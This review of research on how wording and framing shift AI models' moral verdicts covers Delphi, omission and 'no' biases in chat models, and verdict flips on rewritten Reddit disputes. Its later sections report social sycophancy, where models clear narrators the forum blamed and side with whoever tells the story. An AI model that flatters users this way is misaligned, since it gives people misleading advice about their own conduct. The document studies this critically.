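In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to training models to make moral judgments at all, and call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". Several of their arguments are directly relevant to framing.

Critics point out that Delphi judges text, which may be a poor substitute for the situation it describes. In one of the designers' own examples, Delphi rates "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger". In the first phrase, the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim is holding. When a rewording changes the verdict, Delphi may therefore have read an ambiguous sentence differently while applying the same moral standard.

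The labels also mix different kinds of judgment. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible medical advice but hardly a moral judgment. The word "should" is also ambiguous, because "should I do my homework?" can be about a person's wishes, goals or obligations. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found that people's ratings depend on which moral word the question contains. A model trained on a mixture of advice, etiquette and ethics can shift between even more kinds of judgment when the wording changes.

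Their best-known objection is that moral questions have no measurable answer, and that the average view may simply be a common prejudice. When many people guess the weight of an ox, by contrast, the average comes close to the truth because the ox has a weight to measure. They also argue that combining conflicting judgments into one system of verdicts risks making the system contradict itself.

Majority verdicts can contradict each other even when every labeller is consistent. In an invented example, one labeller thinks it acceptable to lie both to a boss and to a friend, a second accepts only the lie to the boss, and a third accepts only the lie to the friend. Two of the three accept each lie, but two of the three also reject the statement that both lies are acceptable. A model that reproduced all three majority verdicts would therefore contradict itself.

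Jiang and colleagues reply that conflicting judgments are no reason in principle to give up, since moral philosophers also start from them and work toward consistent principles. They concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way these philosophers require. They also compare Delphi to an opinion survey, which can report what people believe without recommending it. Talat and colleagues had already rejected this defence, arguing that a system that passes judgment on any situation cannot avoid telling people how things ought to be.

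The comparison with a survey is also weak on framing. A survey reports how many people gave each answer to a question they were asked, whereas Delphi gives a single verdict on almost any text, including many texts that no labeller saw. Its answer about saving 101 people was a prediction of what people would say, and nobody had checked it by asking them.

### Asking the same thing in several ways

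Fraser and colleagues tested which moral principles Delphi had learned. To avoid depending on any single wording, they rewrote each item from standard psychological questionnaires as a set of prompts. They wrote ten prompts for each of the 44 items in one questionnaire, which covers personal freedom, community and religion. For an item about social acceptance, for example, five prompts asked in different ways whether a socially acceptable action was right or wrong, such as whether it "can never be wrong" or "can never be right". The other five asked whether social acceptance was relevant to moral judgment. They gave one point for each answer that agreed with the item and half a point for each neutral answer, then scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1.

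Delphi scored highest on personal freedom on one questionnaire. On a second, it scored highest on care and fairness, and lower on loyalty, authority and purity. Fraser and colleagues note that this profile resembles the views of younger Americans and self-described liberals. They had expected such a match because Delphi's labellers were largely American and younger than the overall population. The result suggests that a classifier can inherit broad moral priorities from its labellers, but it doesn't show whether the classifier also inherits their framing effects.

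Delphi also handled negation well in early trials with the second questionnaire. It agreed with every statement and with the rephrasings, and disagreed with almost all the direct negations. This consistency counts against a simple yes-no bias, and may be due to the many negated statements in Delphi's training. Words such as "sometimes" caused more difficulty. Delphi almost always agreed with statements like "Sometimes I am proud of my country", apparently treating "sometimes" as compatible with "always", whereas people usually take it to mean "sometimes but not always".

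A third questionnaire measures support for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good. For each of its nine items, Fraser and colleagues wrote one scenario that a utilitarian would approve of and one that a utilitarian would condemn. Delphi agreed with every scenario about treating everyone's welfare equally and with none about harming someone for the greater good. In an earlier test by Austerweil, Delphi had approved of killing one person to save 100. The results may differ because of the wording or because the designers updated the model between the tests. Fraser and colleagues could reach Delphi only through its website, so they could not examine the model itself.

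Delphi also gave firmer answers about scenarios describing actions than about those describing failures to act, which it mostly rated as neutral. Some of this difference is reasonable, since giving up a leg to save a stranger's life may be admirable even if refusing isn't wrong. Still, a researcher who asked only about refusals would have found few moral views in Delphi and missed its strong verdicts on actions.

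Using several phrasings gives a better estimate of a model's general leaning than a single question does. But a combined score can hide instability, because ten neutral answers and an even split between agreement and disagreement both give 0.5. To measure framing effects, researchers have to report the answers to each phrasing separately and use only phrasings that ask the same thing. The ten prompts do not all ask the same thing, since a factor can be relevant to moral judgment without settling whether an act is right. Fraser and colleagues also gave Delphi adapted prompts that the people in the earlier surveys had not answered, so their results can be used to compare Delphi's broad profile with those people's, but not its sensitivity to wording.

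### From Delphi to chat models

These results are for a model from 2021, and the main model it was compared with was already old when the journal article appeared. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 to the comparison for that article, and it scored 79.5% on the Norm Bank without examples. They also proposed combining Delphi with explicit rules. They still describe Delphi as an experiment and say it is not ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions.

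Later researchers have mostly studied chat models, sometimes with Delphi's own data, and their tests are better suited to measuring framing effects. For current systems, experiments such as those in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* are better evidence than Delphi's accuracy figures or anecdotes about its failures.

Delphi still has one advantage for studying whether models inherit framing effects from human labels, because researchers can obtain both the model and the labels it was trained on. They could look for wordings that shift the human labels and check whether the same wordings shift the model's verdicts by the same amount.

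## Chat models given the dilemmas of moral psychology

That comparison is rarely possible for commercial chat models, because their developers mostly keep the training data private. Outsiders instead give the same dilemmas to a model and a sample of people, and check whether changing the question shifts the answers of both. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, did this in three experiments with a total of 1,250 people. They found that chat models showed a stronger bias toward inaction than people did, and that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

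### Three experiments on people and models

The first experiment used a representative US sample of 285 people and 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, all since replaced by newer models. Thirteen dilemmas set a greater overall benefit against a moral rule, in situations such as allowing medically assisted suicide or exposing unethical practices at work. The other nine were collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the group's, such as saving water during a drought.

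In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than the participants. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction, more so than the participants did. Dolan reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule, so obedience to rules can't be the whole explanation. In trolley-type dilemmas, a preference for inaction can be mistaken for respect for moral rules because the forbidden option is an act.

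The second experiment, with 474 new participants, varied the wording of the question so that "yes" to one version meant the same action as "no" to another. The third, with 491, switched to everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum that had also supplied some of Delphi's training cases. Cheung and colleagues registered their plans for both experiments in advance, which limits the freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

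*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026), a reanalysis of the published data, reports that each person in the second experiment judged a dilemma in only one version. The human results therefore show differences between groups, not how often individuals switched their answers. The models answered each item hundreds of times, so random variation between runs would have averaged out, but the shift remained.

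### One dilemma in four versions

A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a habit of answering "no", because "no" is often the answer that leaves things as they are. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary both what counts as acting and what the person commits to by answering "no".

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives a dilemma in the style of the Reddit cases. Someone is on an important call while their roommate has a serious problem, so helping means leaving the call. In a variant, the call hasn't started and the person is already sitting with the roommate, so helping means staying there. Each situation can end with a question about helping or about not helping, which makes four versions. The table shows how three imaginary advisers would answer each version. Some of the questions are reworded here to complete the set.

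| Situation | Question | Always answers "no" | Always prefers not to act | Always prefers to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | No (don't help) | No (don't help) | Yes (help) |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call rather than help? | No (help) | Yes (don't help) | No (help) |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help rather than join the call? | No (don't help) | Yes (help) | Yes (help) |
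| With the roommate | Do you leave the roommate to join the call? | No (help) | No (help) | No (help) |

The adviser who always answers "no" gives opposite advice in the same situation, depending on how the caller words the question. If the caller asks whether to leave, the answer means ignoring the roommate, and if the caller asks whether to stay, it means going to help. The adviser who dislikes acting gives the same advice under both wordings and changes it only when the situation changes. No single row is enough to tell the three advisers apart, and in the last row they all give the same answer.

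Using all four versions distinguishes a tendency to answer "no" from a preference for inaction. An adviser who always answers "no" recommends inaction in two of the four versions, as someone with no preference about acting would on average. An adviser who always prefers inaction answers "no" in two versions and "yes" in the other two.

For any pair of exactly opposite questions, the yes-no gap equals the percentage of "no" answers minus the percentage of "yes" answers across the pair. Suppose a model answers "no" 60% of the time to both questions about the caller. Its support for helping is then 40% when the question is about leaving and 60% when it is about staying, a gap of 20 points. Its rate of "no" answers also exceeds its rate of "yes" answers by 20 points.

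### The preference for not acting

404 Media reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it required no action. The article illustrates this with a disliked job that helps many people, asking either "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?". Staying is the altruistic option in both versions, so only the wording changes. The roommate dilemma illustrates the result better because its altruistic option requires action in one version and no action in the other.

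When altruism required action, the models and people both chose the altruistic option about 50% of the time, but probably for different reasons. Suppose that altruism and a dislike of acting each add a fixed number of points to an even split. The models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time when both tendencies favoured it and about 50% of the time when they conflicted, so each tendency is worth about 25 points. This estimate is rough because a share cannot exceed 100%, and the true leanings may be stronger. By the same reasoning, both tendencies are worth about nothing in people, who stayed near 50% either way. An experimenter who tested only the cases where altruism required action would have concluded that the models closely resembled people.

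People do show omission bias in other studies. Yeung, in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, pooled 21 samples from 13 articles and found an average difference of 0.80 between judgments of harmful acts and judgments of harmful omissions (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.09), on a scale nearly the same as Cohen's *d*. If judgments follow a bell curve, as assumed earlier for positive and negative wording, 0.80 corresponds to about 66% of one group and 34% of the other giving the harsher verdict. This effect is larger than the average for wording, though Yeung describes the underlying findings as mixed. The pooled results also include ratings of blame and responsibility, whereas Cheung and colleagues asked what to do.

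It is debatable whether omission bias is a framing effect. Moving the roommate dilemma from "on the call" to "before the call" changes what happens, and someone can reasonably think that walking out on colleagues is worse than not joining them. Many people, including many moral philosophers, hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. On that view, a judge who favours inaction more often than the outcomes alone would justify may be responding to a morally relevant fact. Changing the question from "Do you leave?" to "Do you stay?" within one situation changes none of the facts, so a shift in the judge's decision is much harder to defend.

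### The habit of answering "no"

For the everyday dilemmas, 404 Media gives an average gap between "yes" and "no" answers of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. If the paired questions were exact opposites, about 67% of the most affected model's answers would have been "no", and about 55% of the least affected model's. People's answers would have been split about 52 to 48. The most affected model would therefore have given opposite advice on the same dilemma at least a third of the time, depending only on which question it received. The least affected model's gap was only about twice that of people.

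Wording may still have affected people's answers, even though the human gap was small. Huang calculates from the second experiment's data that the share of people choosing an option shifted by about 12 percentage points on average between framings. These shifts did not consistently favour "no", so they could be sizeable in single dilemmas and still mostly cancel out in an average across dilemmas. Some of the 12 points may reflect chance differences between the groups who saw each version.

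Dolan reports that in the everyday dilemmas the models showed both biases and the participants showed neither. That matches the 4.6-point gap if the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. It also means that the participants did not share the models' preference for inaction in these cases.

These gaps need not mean that the models tend to reject whatever a question proposes. Huang also tested newer models, and attributes most of their yes-no bias to the answer words printed in the prompt and the order in which they appeared.

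### A larger test, with one ambiguity left in

Cheung and colleagues had only 13 moral dilemmas, too few to say much about which kinds of conflict produce omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 pairs of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues started with 680 ambiguous scenarios from an existing collection and had a language model rewrite each in two versions. In one pair, a friend can end the suffering of a badly injured deer by killing it. In the first version the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who wants the same outcome for the deer in both versions will answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Lee and colleagues count answering "no" twice as omission bias, since it leaves the deer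 alive in the first version and dead in the second. They count answering "yes" twice as action bias.

To find difficult cases, they gave a language model five philosophical roles, such as a utilitarian and a follower of Kant, and kept only scenarios in which at least two roles consistently led the model to opposite outcomes. They then tested eight models without assigning them roles. The figures are percentages of pairs.

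| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

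A coin toss would choose the same outcome in half of the pairs, and the two models at the top of the table did so slightly less often. In each of the three families with two sizes (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), the larger model showed less omission bias. Not every chat model strongly prefers inaction, though, since Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action in both versions more than three times as often as it chose inaction in both.

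The selection raised the rates. Averaged over the eight models, omission bias appeared in about 30% of the chosen pairs, about 17% of a random sample from all 657 usable pairs, and about 12% of a sample from the pairs that Lee and colleagues had discarded. The 17% is the better estimate for ambiguous dilemmas in general. The differences also suggest that the bias is strongest when the considerations are closely balanced, which is when people are most likely to want advice.

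The ambiguity comes from the questions, where "no" means inaction in both versions of the deer case and in the first and last rows of the roommate table. A model that favoured the word "no" would therefore give the same answers as one that disliked acting. This design can't separate the two even in principle, because the share of pairs with two "no" answers minus the share with two "yes" answers always equals the surplus of "no" over "yes". For GPT-4o mini that surplus is 42.7 points, and the results don't show how much of it comes from favouring the word and how much from favouring inaction. Two versions are missing, both with "yes" meaning inaction: "Will you leave the deer as it is?" while the friend waits, and "Will you let your friend go ahead?" when he is about to act.

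The same caution applies to the remedy that Lee and colleagues tried. Prompting a model to consider moral principles before answering "yes" or "no" reduced omission bias and made the chosen outcomes more consistent. In some cases, though, as inaction became less frequent, the model more often favoured action in both versions of a dilemma, and a model that moves from two "no" answers to two "yes" answers is as inconsistent as before.

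### Personal and impersonal dilemmas

Earlier models had reproduced a well-known pattern in human moral judgment. People are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when the killing is "impersonal", such as diverting a trolley, than when it is "personal", such as pushing a man off a footbridge. *A moral Turing test* took scenarios of both kinds from an experiment by Joshua Greene and colleagues, and collected yes-or-no judgments with reasons from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Both models showed the same pattern, which the researchers call a moral framing effect.

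The difference between people's verdicts on the switch and footbridge dilemmas is mostly not a framing effect by the definition used here, because the dilemmas differ in their facts. The man on the footbridge dies because his body stops the trolley, while the man on the side track dies as a side effect of saving the others. Pushing someone also requires direct physical force. Philosophers disagree about how much these differences matter, but a substantial share of those Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. A judge who gives different verdicts on the two cases may be applying that principle consistently. A model that treated the cases alike might be missing a difference that people notice.

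To test framing alone, an experimenter would have to keep the push and change only its description, or keep the switch and describe the death in more detail. Comparing one group of stories with another can't isolate the effect of framing, because the stories differ in too many other ways.

The models' agreement with people could also come from memorized text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that language models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns of word use in their training data. The trolley and footbridge cases appear in many textbooks and articles, usually with the fact that people approve of one and object to the other. A model could learn to match these verdicts without acquiring the sensitivity behind them. Huang raises a similar doubt about the dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues,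 since the models may have been trained on the published material and even the human ratings. Memorization is a less likely source of the "no" habit, because the published human answers don't show that habit.

Copying the human procedure exactly doesn't remove every difference either. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet earlier dilemmas in the same words, with the same options and rating scale that people had seen. When a model declined to judge because it was an AI, a standard follow-up asked it to choose an option. But a model may favor an option because of its position or letter, and using an identical questionnaire leaves that bias in the comparison with people, so the study also tested for such biases. The four-version design instead balances several wordings rather than keeping the single one people saw.

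### Small edits that should change the verdict

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its verdict when an edit changes the facts. Dillion and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological research with people's ratings, and their work encouraged the idea of using language models in place of human participants. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea with small wording changes that greatly altered a scenario's meaning. People's ratings shifted more than the models' ratings did.

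In an invented example, hiding a knife *from* a child is sensible, but hiding a knife *for* a child is alarming. The sentences differ by only one word, so a model that judges largely by overall resemblance will rate them too similarly. Such a model could still agree perfectly with people on the original sentence, so high agreement on published scenarios doesn't show that it would agree with them on new ones.

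Schröder and colleagues apply the criticism even to Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. Its developers said it could predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Training on more human data was not enough to make the model respond to differences in wording as people do.

This is the reverse of a framing effect, and the same model can have both faults. It can change its advice because "leave" was replaced with "stay" in a question about the same choice, yet keep its rating when replacing "from" with "for" changes the meaning.

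### Inherited, amplified or new

The difference between responses to personal and impersonal dilemmas is the best candidate for an effect that models inherited from people. Both people and the two GPT-3.5 models showed it, and the texts that such models learn from describe it repeatedly. But the two kinds of dilemma differ in their facts, so this difference is weak evidence that models inherit framing effects in the strict sense.

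The word "amplified" fits the preference for inaction in the traditional moral dilemmas, which Cheung and colleagues found to be stronger in models than in people. This amplification needn't come from a deeper aversion to acting. Huang notes that people split close to 50/50 on these dilemmas, while the models' answers were often nearly unanimous. If people leaned even slightly toward inaction, a model that always gave the majority answer would choose inaction every time.

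That mechanism can't explain the models' answers to the questions about helping others, where people chose the altruistic option equally often whether or not it required action, or to the everyday dilemmas, where by Dolan's account people showed no omission bias. The people tested didn't share the models' preference in those cases. It could still come from other people, such as raters who reward cautious advice, and Cheung and colleagues' fourth experiment points to the fine-tuning of chatbots as the likely origin.

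Most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested leaned toward answering "no", and this bias is clearly new rather than an exaggeration of a human one. People's choices shifted with the wording, but in no consistent direction. A model that exaggerated those shifts would favor "yes" on some dilemmas and "no" on others, so its answers would be roughly balanced overall.

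## Real disputes retold in different ways

Most of these experiments use dilemmas that are a few sentences long, and many have been in print for years. People who ask a chat model about a quarrel took part in it themselves and usually give a longer, messier account. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva tested accounts of this kind, using 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole" (AITA). Users of this Reddit forum, which also supplied cases for Delphi, vote on who was in the wrong. All the posts date from January to March 2025, so the models' training data is less likely to have contained them.

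Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four other language models judged the results. The judges were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, which all now have newer successors. Each judge could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Each also judged the original post three times, and a verdict on an altered post counts as a flip if it differs from that model's most frequent verdict on the original. The models gave 129,156 verdicts on altered posts and 35,268 on the originals.

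### Eleven ways of altering a post

| Kind | Alteration | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Remove a sentence | Cut the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image | 7.9% |
| Surface edit | Change a trivial detail | Set a conversation about an inheritance at breakfast | 6.9% |
| Surface edit | Add an irrelevant sentence | Mention that the weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
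| Persuasion cue | Narrator admits fault | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| Persuasion cue | Others blame the narrator | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| Persuasion cue | Narrator admits a habit | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| Persuasion cue | Narrator denies fault | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Persuasion cue | Others support the narrator | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
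| Persuasion cue | Other party has a habit | "This is just how she always acts" | 10.6% |
| Point of view | First person, without the forum's language | "Am I at fault" replaces "AITA" | 21.3% |
| Point of view | Third person | "The main person dated their partner" replaces "I dated my ex" | 27.3% |

The average flip rates were 7.5% for surface edits, 10.8% for persuasion cues and 24.3% for changes of point of view.

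Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict, but they disagreed about which ones had unintended changes. One reviewer marked such changes in 19 rewrites and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that they both marked only one of the same rewrites. Most of the changes were small, such as a shift in tone, but tone is part of the frame. Even a surface edit can change a detail that may be relevant, such as the narrator's weight in a dispute about body image.

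### Flips and ordinary inconsistency

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have no more effect than running the same prompt again. They put the noise floor at 8.3% on average, ranging from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. But this is the share of original posts on which three runs did not all agree, and three runs have more chances to disagree than two.

It is fairer to compare surface edits with how often a fourth run of the original post would contradict the majority of the first three. Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts on a post, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. Three runs fail to agree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). A fourth run contradicts the majority with probability *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + 4*p*(1 − *p*)), which is always between one third and two thirds as large. The noise floor is therefore about 3% to 5.5%, and surface edits slightly exceed it. The excess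 is clear for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts changed 7.3% of the time against a floor of no more than 2.6%. DeepSeek's results are further evidence that the original comparison is unfair, because under it an irrelevant edit would have cut disagreement from 13.4% to 8.2%.

Many flips don't change whether the narrator is to blame. For example, "the other party is at fault" and "no one is at fault" both clear the narrator. Across all the alterations, 58% of flips did change whether the narrator was to blame, which amounts to about 7% of all verdicts on altered posts. When the point of view was altered, it was about 13% of verdicts. Only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78% of Qwen's.

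Flips were more common where a model was already unsure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 original posts 15 times and measured how much its verdicts varied. In the body of the paper, the correlation between this variation and the flip rate ranges from 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model. The abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71, but for the lower figures they state that, as a safeguard, they kept the runs measuring uncertainty separate from the reference run.

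Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped especially often, but the exact rate is unclear because it is listed as 54.0% in the results section and 30.2% in a passage about one example. The lower figure fits the other data better. The higher figure is from a set of rates for each verdict that, weighted by how often the models reached each one, would imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the overall rate was 12.4%. Verdicts against the other party were the most stable under every kind of change.

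### What the point-of-view versions changed

The original posts are already in the first person, so the first-person version kept their point of view, yet 21.3% of verdicts flipped. This version changed the forum's language and the closing question, and the models also received a different prompt. For the original posts, the prompt named the forum and offered its labels, such as "Not the Asshole". For the rewritten posts, the prompt described an ethical dilemma and offered labels such as "Not at fault".

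The third-person version raised the flip rate by only six more points. Even that increase may not come from the change of person alone, because the instructions for the rewrite also asked for "clear and neutral language" and for roles in place of individuals. For example, "He gave me his old gaming chair" became a gift from "their partner", which removed the giver's sex as well as the first-person voice. To test point of view alone, an experimenter would have to change the pronouns and keep the prompt, labels and tone the same.

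These results show that the models judged differently when a post looked like an entry on this forum. Without the forum's language, they less often blamed one person and more often blamed everyone or no one. One possible reason is that the models learned the forum's habits from its archived threads and imitate them when they recognise the format. If so, they inherited a narrow sensitivity to the customs of one community. The experiment can't confirm this, because the forum's users voted only on the original posts and no people judged the rewritten ones.

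### The sentence that backfired

In one post, a man says caffeine gives his girlfriend severe anxiety. When she asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure and nudged her to reconsider. She was upset and felt judged. He ended the post by asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models answered that no one was at fault.

The rewrite kept the conversation over the tea the same but replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models then blamed him. Claude's explanation called him "paternalistic", and Qwen's called him "judgmental and unsupportive".

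Whether this was an error is debatable. The edit replaced an expression of doubt with one of confidence, and a man who sees nothing to regret after upsetting his partner may be revealing something about how he treats her. That could justify a lower opinion of him, but it is a weaker reason to change the verdict on what he did, because he formed his view of the argument after it was over.

The tea case is also extreme, since self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Still, the three cues meant to help the narrator more often hurt, turning 1,404 verdicts against the narrator and 938 in the narrator's favour. The three cues meant to hurt the narrator usually did so, turning 1,931 verdicts against and 601 in favour. The most effective was the report that other people blamed the narrator, which raised the share of verdicts against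 the narrator by 4.3 points.

Several of these cues are evidence, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a model could reasonably change its verdict in response to them. For example, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" describes earlier behaviour, and the opinion of friends who know both parties is a form of testimony. Only the narrator's own admission or denial of fault leaves the reported events unchanged, so those two cues come closest to testing framing.

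### Changing how the verdict is requested

In the main experiment, each model received the instructions and the post in one message, then gave its verdict followed by its reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried three other protocols. In one, the model gave its reasons before its verdict. In another, the instructions were in the system prompt, a separate message that developers use for standing instructions. In the third, the model received only the post and was free to reply as it would to an ordinary user. The flip rates below are for 100 unaltered posts.

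| Model | Reasons first | Instructions moved | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Moving the instructions or asking for the reasons first adds no information about the dispute, so a changed verdict in either column is hard to defend.

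Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than any change to the story. The comparison is uneven, because they chose the posts for this test so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. It had therefore blamed everyone or no one in half of the posts, and those verdicts flip most easily. In the full collection, more than half of all verdicts blamed the other party, and those are the most stable. The rates of about 23% are already no higher than the 24.3% for point of view, and they would probably be lower on the full collection.

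The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the 55%, which is also the least reliable figure. Free-form replies contain no label, so another language model assigned them. On 59 replies, two people chose the same label 67.8% of the time, while the model agreed with one of them only 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%. The model labeled replies as having no verdict about twice as often as the people did, so some of the 55% must be coding error.

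Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, and the answer depended heavily on the format. Across the whole protocol test, models put the sole blame on the narrator in 38.2% of verdicts when they gave the verdict first, but in only 9.2% of free-form replies. The coding model found no verdict in about 21% of the free-form replies to unaltered posts. Even if all of those hid a verdict against the narrator, the total would reach only about 30%. The free-form replies mostly offered sympathy and practical advice, so someone who pastes a dispute into a chat window without asking for a label is much less likely to hear that they were in the wrong.

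Models that write out long reasoning before answering were hardly more consistent. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols for 69.2% of posts with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini did much better than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but those two models differ in more than their reasoning.

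The reasoning models gave less consistent verdicts on posts where they rechecked their conclusions, probably because difficult posts cause both the rechecking and the inconsistency. Much of the rechecking was shallow. In the paper's table, 85.6% of the reasoning texts contained some rechecking (the main text gives 45.8%), but only 28.4% contained a check strong enough that it might have changed the verdict.

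### When each side tells the story

A more radical retelling has the other party describe the dispute. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used posts from the same forum to study whether models protect a user's self-image when criticism is warranted. In one post, visitors to a park without bins left their bags of rubbish on a tree branch. The most popular comment blamed them, but GPT-4o cleared them and called their intention to clean up "commendable". On average, eight models cleared 42% of the narrators the forum had blamed.

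That result could mean that the models are more lenient than the forum. So in a later version of the work, which tested 11 models, Cheng and colleagues presented disputes from both sides. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever party was telling the story.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 pairs of posts. In one post from a pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out "for a much-needed night with my coworkers". A model told both that they were not in the wrong.

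Klem and Peters argue that siding with both parties requires inconsistent moral judgments, but it might not, for two reasons. First, the accounts can contain different facts. The teenager's excerpt, for example, omits any mention of a much-needed night. Second, the models had to choose between only two labels, at fault and not at fault. A judge who thought the mother was entitled to go out and the teenager was entitled to be annoyed could clear both without contradiction. This is less plausible across the whole collection, because the forum had held the other party responsible in every dispute.

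A model that tends to answer "not at fault" would also appear to side with whoever tells the story. The paired deer dilemmas had the same weakness. An outsider's account of the same quarrel would help to separate this tendency from a bias toward the narrator, because only the tendency should persist when neither party is telling the story.

The same model can also behave very differently depending on how people access it. Researchers usually send prompts through a programming interface, whereas the public uses a website or an app. Klem and Peters tested both and found that DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but in 43.0% on its website. ChatGPT's rate, by contrast, was 24.2 points higher on its website. Random variation does not explain these differences, since 91.4% of the website results were the same in all three repetitions. The companies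 may add hidden instructions to their websites, but Klem and Peters could not identify the cause from this experiment. Flip rates measured through a programming interface may therefore be too high or too low for the public version.

*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 sided with both parties less often. This was a small five-week course project, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, long reasoning may help with one-sided accounts even though it does little for consistency between protocols.

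Siding with whoever tells the story is compatible with the tea case, where a narrator's self-defence counted against him, if models largely accept narrators' choice of facts but discount narrators' opinions of their own conduct. A user would then gain more from leaving out an awkward detail than from insisting on being right.

### Changes that may properly alter a verdict

Some changes to a case ought to matter. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied changes known to affect people's judgments. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages from a gang is to kill its leader. One variation spells out the benefit of breaking the rule against killing, another makes the hostages "your family", and a third adds vivid suffering.

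They tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas. To reduce the influence of how the questions were asked, they put each one in three forms and with the options in both orders, ten times each. They then subtracted each model's probability of choosing to break the rule in the original dilemma from its probability in the altered one. For nearly every model, the alterations made rule-breaking more likely, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strongly favoured the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

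In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, making the victims family members had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, and spelling out the benefit had the smallest, at 8.3. For the models, on average, spelling out the benefit had the largest effect and making the victims family members had the smallest. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as people did, but this last comparison is unreliable because the sample was small. If the participants were spread evenly, about 33 saw each version of a dilemma. The standard error of the human shift on a single dilemma is then about 12 points, as large as the typical shift, so even a model that perfectly matched the wider population would have correlated poorly with this sample.

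The survey also can't show which shifts are justified. Many people think they may do more for their families than for strangers, while a strict impartialist would call favoring family a bias. Spelling out an already obvious benefit adds no fact, so it looks more like a frame. The dilemma has to state the facts clearly enough for a reader to tell whether a new version changes them or only the framing.

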